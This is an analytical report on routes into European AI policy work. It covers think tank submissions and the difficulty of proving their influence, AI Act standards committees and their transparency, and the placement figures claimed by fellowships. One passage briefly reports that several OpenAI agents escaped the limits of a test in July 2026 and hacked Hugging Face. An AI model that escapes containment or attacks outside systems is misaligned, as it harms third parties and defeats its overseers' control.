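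The European Commission adopted its final *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) on 5 March. Its measures include a package for future-oriented policymaking and more use of foresight, according to The Good Lobby's *EU unveils first intergenerational fairness strategy*. They also include an index of how well countries protect young and future generations, and work on "future literacy" in policymaking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils strategy to balance today's gains with future generations' needs*.

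| CFG's request | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory assessments of how policies affect future generations | Partly adopted | The policymaking package has a similar aim, but an index measures countries and does not test each policy in advance. |
| A central agency to enforce digital laws | Apparently absent | It is not among the main measures reported. |
| Reform of public procurement | Already planned | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already made the case, and CFG quotes her. |
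| Permanent citizens' assemblies | Already planned in part | A citizens' panel had helped to prepare the strategy, but CFG wanted permanent ones. |
| Foresight skills for officials | Already planned | CFG asked the Commission to "continue" its existing programmes. |
| Deliberate choices about which technologies to speed up or slow down | Apparently absent | CFG itself criticises the strategy as weak on governing technology. |
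| Turn RAISE, the Commission's AI research initiative, into a laboratory for trustworthy frontier AI | Already planned in part | RAISE already existed. CFG's design for it is not among the main measures reported. |
| Zones with fast permits for AI computing | Apparently absent | CFG wanted them under a different law, the planned Cloud and AI Development Act. |

None of CFG's requests was adopted without qualification. The requests about policymaking, which were closest to the strategy's purpose, did best. A strategy on fairness between generations was unlikely to settle building permits for data centres. CFG may have included the AI requests mainly to put them in front of officials again, which takes little effort, but they made the submission longer and less focused.

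The Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) *Europe is finally thinking about the future* called the strategy historic but "dangerously safe" on technology. CFG had contributed to the process but didn't claim a victory, and its frank verdict is more believable than most organisations' accounts of their own impact.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The match on incident reporting looks like CLTR's clearest success, but it has at least two other explanations. One is that many people wanted the same thing. In CLTR's 2024 paper *AI incident reporting*, Tommy Shaffer Shane cited support from a broad consensus of experts, the US and Chinese governments, and the EU. This support was a good argument for the policy, but it makes it harder to credit CLTR with the result.

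The other explanation is that events prompted the interest in incident reporting. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September the chair of another Commons committee asked the minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Any competent committee would probably have looked at incident reporting after the hack, even without CLTR.

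CLTR may still have mattered, because politicians who suddenly need a policy tend to adopt one that somebody has already worked out. Years of papers on incident reporting could have shaped the details even if the hack created the demand. Comparing details such as which incidents count, who receives the report and how quickly would test this. If the committee had copied an unusual definition from CLTR, that would be much better evidence than the shared heading "incident reporting".

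The human rights inquiry has the same problem. RAI0087 asked for AI principles in law and a risk-based approach, and drew on the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention on AI. The committee recommended all of this in some form, but the overlap alone does not establish that the submission influenced it. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also called for regulation based on human rights, and the committee had its own special adviser, Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics.

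Organisations in Brussels often lobby together. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025* with four other bodies, including RAND Europe. A separate coalition of NGOs campaigned on the same intergenerational fairness strategy as CFG and still wants a dedicated working party of member states, according to Kuslits in *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*. Coalitions probably make a request more persuasive, but they also make it nearly impossible to tell which organisation's work was persuasive.

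Politicians disagree about where an idea came from, or at least emphasise different sources. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out principles for AI safety to a committee of MPs. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that many of these principles were already in *Guardrails for growth*, the report of the committee Byrne chairs. Burnham had instead quoted a letter from UK AISI received the day before. A think tank that had advised Byrne's committee, UK AISI or both could claim some credit, but outsiders could not check the claim.

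Footnotes are better evidence, since they show which sources a report cites. Lancaster University advises academics that committees are more likely to quote oral evidence than written evidence. The opening of *Guardrails for growth* fits this, as three of its first six footnotes cite oral evidence and none cites a written submission. Six footnotes are a tiny sample, but they suggest that a written submission's main value may be in securing an invitation to give oral evidence, which usually goes to someone senior.

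Much of the strongest advice is never published, such as CLTR's six commentaries on the Cabinet Office's draft risk assessments. Officials can change a draft far more easily than a published policy, so a good comment at that stage may have more effect than a dozen consultation responses. But without the drafts and the comments, outsiders can't tell whether CLTR changed a major judgement, corrected a date or had no effect. A record based on published submissions therefore probably understates the influence of organisations that advise privately. An organisation's own list of private advice shows that it was active, but not whether the advice had any effect.

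### Junior authors and AI drafting

The public record contains little information about who wrote what. CLTR named its head of AI policy as a co-author of the 2022 evidence, and CFG presented its Biotech Act response as the work of the organisation. Universities seem to credit individual authors more readily. Mestre and colleagues, for example, included a postdoctoral researcher among their named authors. Putting the organisation's name on a submission makes sense, because the organisation has to stand behind it. But a junior employee may then spend a year drafting and have nothing a future employer can verify without calling a former manager.

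Hardly any public evidence shows how much of this drafting AI now does. In the nearest example, which concerns an earlier stage of the work, The Future Society (2026) transcribed and anonymised several hours of expert discussions on preventing serious AI incidents and analysed them with the help of the software platform deliberAIde. Sorting such notes by hand is a typical task for junior staff.

Current models can turn consultation questions and a think tank's earlier reports into a competent first draft. If organisations use them that way, junior staff will spend less time writing and more time checking facts, deciding what to ask for and finding out which official is responsible, which are more valuable skills in a ministry. But people have usually learned to judge a draft by writing bad ones and having someone correct them, and a junior who starts from a fluent machine draft may get less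 of that practice.

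## Work on AI standards committees

An NGO employee on a standards committee can write part of the rules, whereas someone who answers a consultation comments on a policy that officials will write. Committee work takes years, and most of it happens in private.

The AI Act leaves much of its detail to standards committees. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must reduce the system's remaining risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act gives no threshold. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards requested by the Commission, should supply the missing detail. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to prove compliance themselves, so most will probably use the standards.

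### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the UK. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request that lists what the standards must cover. It sent the first request on AI in May 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it with a revised one in 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021, drafts the standards in five working groups. The experts in a working group speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries, and try to reach a consensus on the text. Commission officials attend as observers who explain the law and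 criticise drafts but don't write the standard or vote on it.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can then comment through the national standards body without belonging to it, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Some countries close their consultations before the European deadline, so a small organisation can easily miss the chance to comment. The working group deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. To save time, they have decided that drafts for the AI Act may go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

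A published standard carries a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and its own request, and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after that, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. By February 2026, the Commission had cited no standard for the AI Act.

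The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. At JTC 21's plenary meeting that November, its officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The same month, the Commission proposed applying the rules for high-risk systems only once standards and other support were available. The shortage of experts gives the committee good reason to welcome competent newcomers from NGOs.

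### The AI risk management standard

James Gealy of SaferAI is co-project leader of the draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228. In November 2025 the working group was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text and hoped to finish by mid-December. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the public enquiry and 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, which is nearly four years after the Commission's first request.

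Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the 71-page draft. It first describes what the software is for and how employers might foreseeably misuse it, for instance by rejecting low-ranked applicants without reading their applications. It then looks for hazards, such as training data from a workforce with few older women, and works out who could suffer harm and how. It estimates how likely and severe that harm is and compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the company changes the software, checks that the change works and evaluates the remaining risk. It records all this and continues to collect information after the sale.

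Under the draft, providers must set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the drafters specify no acceptable level. The Act sets no threshold either, so companies are given only a procedure for choosing one. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, that standards usually focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. In the same investigation, *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could tick every box and still sell a harmful system.

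The drafters' work is easiest to see in the definitions, because a note after each borrowed definition lists the changes. For "harm", they started from an international definition that covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. They removed property and the environment, which now count only when the damage can affect people's health or rights. They also added interference with fundamental rights, which they defined as requiring no actual damage. A provider that follows this definition must therefore treat reading someone's private data without consent as harm, even if nothing else happens.

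Smaller changes matter too. The drafters copied the Act's definition of an AI system but changed "may" to "can", because in standards "may" normally grants permission and "can" describes a possibility.

The definition of "risk" had caused a dispute. International AI standards treat risk mainly as something an organisation faces. One expert who sits on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The May 2026 draft instead combines the probability of harm with its severity, as product safety standards do, and its scope excludes risks to organisations. The critics evidently prevailed on this point. Outsiders can't tell how much Gealy or anyone else contributed, because the committee's discussions are confidential.

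The subject is also only loosely related to SaferAI's main concern. The standard covers high-risk systems, so it will apply to hiring software and medical devices more often than to the most capable models, for which the Act relies on a code of practice. Gealy's other project is closer to frontier risk. According to the AI Standards Hub, Gealy edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an international specification on benchmarking and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) for advanced language models.

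### Two ways in for an NGO

An NGO can take part in JTC 21's work through a national standards body, such as AFNOR in France, DIN in Germany or BSI in the UK. It pays a membership fee and joins the body's "mirror committee", which follows JTC 21 and agrees the country's position. It then asks to join the national delegation. SaferAI's representatives attended the November 2025 plenary this way. Only national bodies can vote on a draft, so an NGO that persuades its mirror committee can change a vote. However, its employee has to accept that the delegation will present the agreed national position, even if the employee argued against it in the mirror committee. Because BSI is still a member after Brexit, this route is also open to staff of London think tanks.

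The alternative is liaison status, which lets a European organisation take part in its own name but without a vote. EU law provides a funded version of this status for four organisations: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. The equality network Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights also seem to attend in their own names.

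In slides for a January 2026 event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC described its right to give a formal opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". To influence the votes, it would need an expert in each of the 34 member countries, which it doesn't have.

Liaison organisations can still influence drafting considerably. SBS convenes the working group writing the risk management standard, and ETUC leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* credits ETUC with active work on both the risk and the quality management standards. But the national route is probably better for a small organisation without members across Europe, because one well-placed employee can affect both the text and a vote.

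### The link to international standards

JTC 21's international counterpart is SC 42, a subcommittee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritise international standards that meet European legal and market requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory, using the two associations' figures, reported that 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones in 2023. It also found that more than a third of the projects on JTC 21's published list closely resembled ISO/IEC standards.

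A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, delayed European work for more than a year. Large American companies wanted it to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, according to an expert who sits on both the international and European committees. The Commission judged it unsuitable because its purpose and its concept of risk differ from the Act's. JTC 21, the European committee, wrote its own standard for the Act, prEN 18286. In November 2025 it also circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, which would not cover everything in the Act.

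Some projects, such as a standard on how AI systems log events, stay under international leadership. An NGO that attends only JTC 21 may therefore receive a text whose structure was settled elsewhere. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that even the four funded groups have no automatic place at ISO/IEC and would need double the resources to take part there. Gealy works on both committees, which gives SaferAI an advantage over many larger NGOs.

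### Counts of committee members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom others had clearly described as members and a few from conference profiles. Of the 143 people they found, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

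The researchers also looked at national mirror committees that publish their membership, with similar results. A dash means that the investigation gives no figure.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | – | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| UK (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
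| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | – | – |

The count for JTC 21 is incomplete, because the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants may be overrepresented because they can win clients by advertising such work.

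The Commission later cited a different result, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only registered members can use. Corporations alone made up only 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's list, so the two findings could both be right if many consultants described themselves as independents. In that case, the dispute is mostly about whom consultants represent, and they don't have to disclose their clients.

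About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the plenary in Copenhagen on 18–21 November 2025, and observers came from Japan and Canada. ETUC's newsletter lists several civil society groups that attended but doesn't break down the 200 by employer, so the figures don't show how many worked for such groups.

Headcounts also don't show how the work gets done. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several anonymously. One had seen people from seven countries support the same view in a meeting and later realised they all had the same line manager. An officer on a national committee said about twenty of its people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Interviewees who spoke to a group that campaigns against corporate influence may have been unusually critical, but Hallensleben, as chair, also said large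 corporations typically had more resources than non-profits. If only five people write the standards, a single NGO expert with enough time can have a lot of influence. The few civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference.

In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that clearly more civil society experts were involved than in work on other safety laws. Both points are reasonable, but civil society involvement in that other work is a low bar for standards that deal with fundamental rights.

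*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute before the Act became law, argued that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The expertise has probably improved since then. The risk management draft includes an annex of about five pages on fundamental rights, and equality and children's rights groups now take part. Their participation does less for legitimacy as long as the public can't see who else is on the committees.

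### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so drafting them should be as open as other lawmaking.

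The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the court's rulings on access don't extend to drafts and minutes. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which forbid conflicts of interest, because they would exclude every AI provider from a committee that needs their technical knowledge. This is a good objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but a weak one to publishing their names.

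In an annex to that reply, CEN and CENELEC cited a rule that working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on them. They also said they had given the public more information about AI standards than usual, through a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss which legal powers the Commission had to demand more openness.

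Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more, but still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The office's press notice was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

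The rules may change. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, Adach (2026) reported that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standards, with new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. The Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate it.

### Skills, time and money

Committee work teaches precise drafting better than most other think tank work because reviewers test each requirement. Under the checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, avoid reinterpreting the law, and include repeatable tests. A hypothetical requirement that "the system shall treat applicants fairly" would fail. A better version might be, "When only the applicant's first name changes, the score shall stay the same in at least 99 of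 100 test pairs." Someone still has to defend the figure of 99, but a company can run the test and an inspector can check it.

The checklist doesn't fit every case. For example, one criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it, but the risk management draft has a clause on the competence of personnel. Junior staff who have to work out whether such a clause can stay learn how a regulator reads a text.

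Conformity assessment, showing that a product meets the rules, is the most specialised subject. Each harmonised standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and anyone who prepares one has to know both texts well. CEN and CENELEC ran a webinar on this annex for the four funded organisations in December 2025. AFNOR is using EU money to prepare a course for current and future JTC 21 members. Most think tanks advertise less formal training than this.

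Negotiating by consensus is harder to teach. One committee member told Corporate Europe Observatory that a well-timed request for clarification, or an abstention that prompts others to object, can be more effective than open opposition. National officials negotiate in much the same way in Brussels, so this experience should be useful in a ministry.

This work takes a long time to learn. One non-profit expert needed nine months just to get access to documents, while some colleagues had been doing the work for twenty years. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described combining members' feedback with active participation in meetings as a full-time job. A junior employee on a two-year contract would be there for only about half the time between the request for the risk management standard and its publication.

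Gealy was an experienced recruit. An OECD.AI biography lists fifteen years in the US and European space industries, including the testing and launch of spacecraft that supply the International Space Station. Engineers in that industry spend much of their time on what could go wrong, so Gealy was probably contributing to the committee as much as learning from it. A beginner could still learn a lot from preparing comments for someone with Gealy's experience.

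Participants usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and their employers pay for their time. EU grants to the four recognised organisations average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. These grants cover standards on every subject, not only AI. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of the organisations' costs, but the complaint at ETUC's January 2026 presentation was still that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part.

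SaferAI is not one of the four, but experts from such organisations can seek support from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded scheme for individual experts who need money to do standards work. The Commission has also offered grants to bring in people from civil society, universities and small firms. This project funding can pay for an expert's travel and some working days, but an NGO needs steadier income to keep someone on a committee for four years.

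This work could plausibly lead to a job with a regulator. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit for regulation and compliance. Committee members therefore meet the people who will interpret the Act, and those officials can judge their work over several years. The Commission has also decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff instead of outside consultants, a task that requires the knowledge committee members acquire.

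Corporate Europe Observatory recorded where members worked at one point in time, and the committee used a questionnaire to ask current participants about their background and interests. Neither followed people after they left, so neither shows how many moved into policy jobs. But most of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list mention the committee on public profiles, so a researcher could look them up again and count how many now work for the AI Office or a national authority.

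## Fellowships and their reported results

Think tanks rarely publish what became of their former junior staff, but fellowship programmes often report what their fellows went on to do, partly to persuade donors. A fellowship in this field selects a few dozen people a year, trains them for weeks or months and tries to get them into AI policy or research. The outcome figures are the closest thing to statistics on how people enter European AI policy, but the programmes compile them themselves and sometimes publish them only in recruitment posts or fundraising appeals.

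### The Talos Fellowship

The Talos Fellowship is the most relevant programme because it places people in think tanks such as SaferAI and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). The organisation Training for Good launched it in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. The first round placed seven fellows in European think tanks, and Training for Good then closed six of the seven or so programmes it had tried, largely to concentrate on this one. By 2023 the programme had placed 13 fellows, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*. In 2024 the fellowship became a separate organisation, the Talos Network, with two intakes a year.

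Applicants for spring 2025 sent a CV and short essays, which Talos expected to take about an hour. According to Ogar's *Talos Fellowship* (2024), Talos wanted excellent writers and speakers who could produce good work under pressure, preferably with a background in machine learning or public policy. It strongly preferred EU citizens, because many of the most important jobs in the EU institutions are closed to others, but it would consider exceptional non-citizens with at least three years of relevant experience. The 2023 round was open only to EU citizens, according to Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023*. On paper, selection was stricter in the first round, for which Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* lists an application form, a test task of one to two hours and an interview.

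Israel Mason-Williams, a doctoral student who joined the Talos fellowship in spring 2025, was one of 20 fellows chosen from "thousands of applicants", according to *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025). If that is right, Talos accepted at most one applicant in a hundred, and those it accepted probably had good prospects already.

The programme starts with eight weeks of online study, which Mason-Williams combined with a PhD. Each week the fellows read about a subject such as the geopolitics of AI or the regulation of computing power, debated it and heard from experts. They then spent a week in Brussels, where they met people from the AI Office and several NGOs and attended workshops on the EU policy cycle, pitching a policy and strategic communication. The week ended at a bar popular with people who work in EU policy. The introductions may help someone who wants a job in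 Brussels as much as the workshops do.

Some fellows stop there and receive coaching on how to start a career. Others go on to a Talos-funded placement of four to six months at a host organisation. Talos Network names 13 hosts, including five of the six organisations described at the start: the Ada Lovelace Institute, CFG, The Future Society, interface and SaferAI. Most of the others are also think tanks or NGOs, and none is a ministry or an EU institution. Placements are therefore usually junior think tank jobs for which the think tank pays no wages.

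The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took three fellows in October 2025, according to its *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. Thomas van Damme, who had studied resilience to misinformation at the University of Antwerp, went to work on scenarios for the future of AI. Jonathan Jacqueminet, who had a background in economics and public policy, joined CFG's AI policy research and outreach. Zoe Kratira brought technical training in machine learning to research on AI safety and EU policy. All three already had useful knowledge, and CFG mainly gave them a chance to apply it to policy.

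The pay is good by the standards of Brussels internships. *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open* listed up to €2,250 a month for 2024, nearly twice the top rate that CEPS, one of the hosts, advertised for its own AI policy intern in 2026. Talos therefore probably allows some people to take jobs they could not otherwise afford.

### The figure of 58 out of 83

In a November 2025 appeal for donations, Talos reported that, by its own count, 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70 per cent, had moved into "roles directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". Talos doesn't list the 58 people, define a qualifying role or say when it checked, so a six-month contract that ended in 2023 could count as much as a permanent post at the AI Office.

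The number of fellows counted as having moved into the field depends on the definition. Of three fellows, a broad definition would include all of them, while one limited to permanent policy jobs might include none. Kathrin Gardhouse went from a Talos placement at The Future Society to a summer research fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, according to LawAI's *Kathrin Gardhouse*. The post is relevant but temporary, and Gardhouse had already been an AI governance consultant, so "moved into" the field is a poor description. Kratira is listed on a Centre for Future Generations staff page beside colleagues who appear to be permanent, but the page says only that Kratira joined as a Talos fellow, so an outsider can't tell whether CFG has since offered a job. Mason-Williams stayed in the PhD, organised events for Talos alumni in London and presented a paper on how unreliable AI research can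 mislead policymakers.

Talos also gives no breakdown by employer. It names the European Commission, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and national parliaments, but also the OECD, RAND Europe, CEPS and more than a dozen other think tanks. Its published figures would fit a hypothetical 12 of the 58 working in government (14 per cent of alumni) or a hypothetical 30 (36 per cent). The 70 per cent is the rate of entry into AI policy and safety as a whole, so it isn't evidence that fellows become officials at a similar rate.

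Talos doesn't say what the other 25 alumni are doing. Some may be studying or working for companies, and recent fellows may still be looking for a job. The total is also slightly uncertain, because the same appeal mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people. Talos may have left out a cohort that had just finished, but it doesn't say so. Its target for 2030 implies a lower placement rate than the one it reports. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, an earlier appeal, gives the goal as more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people in AI policy careers, or about half. Talos may be being cautious, or it may define "careers" more strictly than "roles".

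In late 2023 Training for Good announced an external evaluation of the fellowship and expected to publish the results in early 2024. Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator, later reviewed the public claims of 17 AI safety talent programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). At the time, Talos had published no impact report, and the 70 per cent figure appeared only in the donation appeal. Thomas-Walters also found that LASR Labs, a research programme, gives its 90 per cent figure only in recruitment posts.

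### What employers told 80,000 Hours

Talos's appeal also cites a survey as independent confirmation that it is the "#2 source of AI policy talent globally", but the survey found something narrower. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, asked 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations about their hiring needs and the best ways for applicants to improve their skills. Its *Survey results* (2025) reports that Talos came second, behind BlueDot Impact's online courses, among the few programmes that respondents mentioned more than once.

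Employers in the 80,000 Hours survey recommended Talos as training, but they did not report how many people they had hired from it, and the survey covered AI safety as a whole, not only policy. 80,000 Hours did not publish how many respondents named each programme, and with 38 respondents a programme could rank second with only a handful of mentions. Some respondents may also run organisations that host Talos fellows. It is still a good result for a small European programme, which ranked ahead of better-known ones such as the MATS research programme.

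Other answers in the survey support Talos's case more than the ranking does. Respondents struggled to hire both people with policy experience and European citizens who know about AI. Talos is aimed at these shortages, since it selects mostly EU citizens, teaches them about AI policy and gives some of them six months of policy work. Several respondents said that a course or fellowship can provide enough background in AI for non-technical jobs if the applicant is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience.

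That condition matters for new graduates. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that more than ten hiring managers most needed people who could lead work independently, with years of experience or a few impressive projects behind them. A placement could produce one such project, but it can't replace several years in a ministry.

### GovAI, ERA and other programmes

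The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, runs a larger fellowship. Its fellows stay for three months and write a research paper or report under supervision. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. This teaches fellows to choose a policy question and answer it at length. A Talos placement is closer to ordinary think tank work, in which the employer chooses the question.

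GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows, fewer than one for every 200 applications, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The director's note in the same report gives the number of fellows as 74. About 60 per cent of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or different fields, including other kinds of AI safety work.

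This looks worse than Talos's 70 per cent but is probably a stricter measure. GovAI checks at a fixed time and excludes temporary jobs and technical safety research. Talos's wording might cover both, as well as jobs held at other times. GovAI also says in general terms what happened to the rest. Like Talos, it doesn't say how many alumni work in government. It lists UK AISI, the US Senate, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among their destinations, so some alumni go to the companies that governments are trying to regulate.

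GovAI's year-long Research Scholar posts, of which there were 15 in 2025, come closer to training for government. GovAI lets some staff go on part-time or full-time secondment to the UK science and technology department (DSIT) or the OECD. A scholar on secondment does an official's work and gets feedback on it from officials, which a think tank placement seldom provides. Scholars who left in 2025 went to UK AISI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft, among others. GovAI has built its first full database of what alumni did next, and publishing the totals could answer most of the questions about where they go.

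ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 people but gives no placement rate. Its *Alumni outcomes* instead names 27 alumni and their employers. Three work at UK AISI and one at its American counterpart. Because ERA chose whom to name, four out of 27 is weak evidence of where the other 170 or more work.

Adding up the programmes' successful alumni overstates how many people entered the field when some people hold several fellowships in a row. The same page lists Claire Dennis, who held an ERA fellowship in 2023, then became a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Both programmes can fairly count Dennis as a success, although the field gained only one person. Gardhouse, who moved from Talos to another fellowship, could also be counted twice.

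BlueDot claims that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition, total or method behind the number. ML4Good, which runs short courses across Europe, responded to the criticism by publishing an impact assessment with a survey response rate and a cost per outcome. One participant in its governance course in Lyon, a mid-career project manager, had already read 80,000 Hours' book and found the course on the 80,000 Hours job board, according to *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*. People like that were already looking for a way into the field before they took a course.

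### What an additional entrant costs

Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year, or €50,000 per fellow. If 70 per cent of them, or 35 fellows, enter the field, in line with Talos's figure, the cost per entrant is about €71,000. This equals the cost per additional person in AI policy only if none of the 35 would have entered without Talos. If half would have entered anyway, Talos adds 17 or 18 people, at about €143,000 each.

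| Share of the 35 entrants who would have entered anyway | Additional entrants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | €71,000 |
| A quarter | 26 | €95,000 |
| Half | 17–18 | €143,000 |
| Three quarters | 9 | €286,000 |

All of these figures are too high for the fellowship alone, because the budget also covers a new programme for people with at least ten years' experience, whose year-long placements cost €50,000 each. Talos puts a six-month junior placement at €20,000 and a fellow's week in Brussels at €1,000. Even if all 50 fellows took a placement, these two items would cost €1.05 million, well under half the budget. The rest pays for Talos's staff, the online course, the alumni network and the senior programme, but Talos doesn't say how it is divided. Excluding the senior programme may not lower the figures much, because Conrad's earlier appeal, made before that programme existed,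 gave a broadly similar annual budget of about $2.9 million. That budget included some expansion, however, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The calculation also leaves out the time hosts spend on supervision and the wages fellows could have earned elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, which is also one of the hosts, gave the fellowship a $129,000 grant, which would pay for five or six junior placements (Future of Life Institute, *Talos Network*, 2026).

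The €143,000 for an additional person would cover the salary of an entry-level Analyst at The Future Society for a little over two and a half years. A donor who cares about the amount of policy work should therefore prefer the fellowship only if the people it adds stay in the field longer than that, if they do better work than the Analyst, or if someone else pays their salaries, as the state does when a fellow joins a ministry.

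### Comparing fellows with rejected applicants

The cost depends heavily on the share who would have entered anyway, which nobody knows for Talos. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an older study of a programme that introduces people to AI safety research, gives an idea of how large that share can be. In a survey of former participants, 17 of 24 respondents (71 per cent) worked in the field or had side projects in it, almost exactly Talos's rate. But Arb Research also tracked 101 people from three online camps and found that 21 had published on AI for the first time afterwards. After setting aside those with earlier research experience, it judged that 8 had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

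Part of the gap between 8 per cent and 71 per cent comes from the methods used, since enthusiasts are more likely to answer surveys and counting publications misses people who do other useful work. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and two of Arb's directors were former participants, which makes the modest result more believable. The result can't be applied to Talos, because a six-month paid placement ought to change more careers than a part-time research project.

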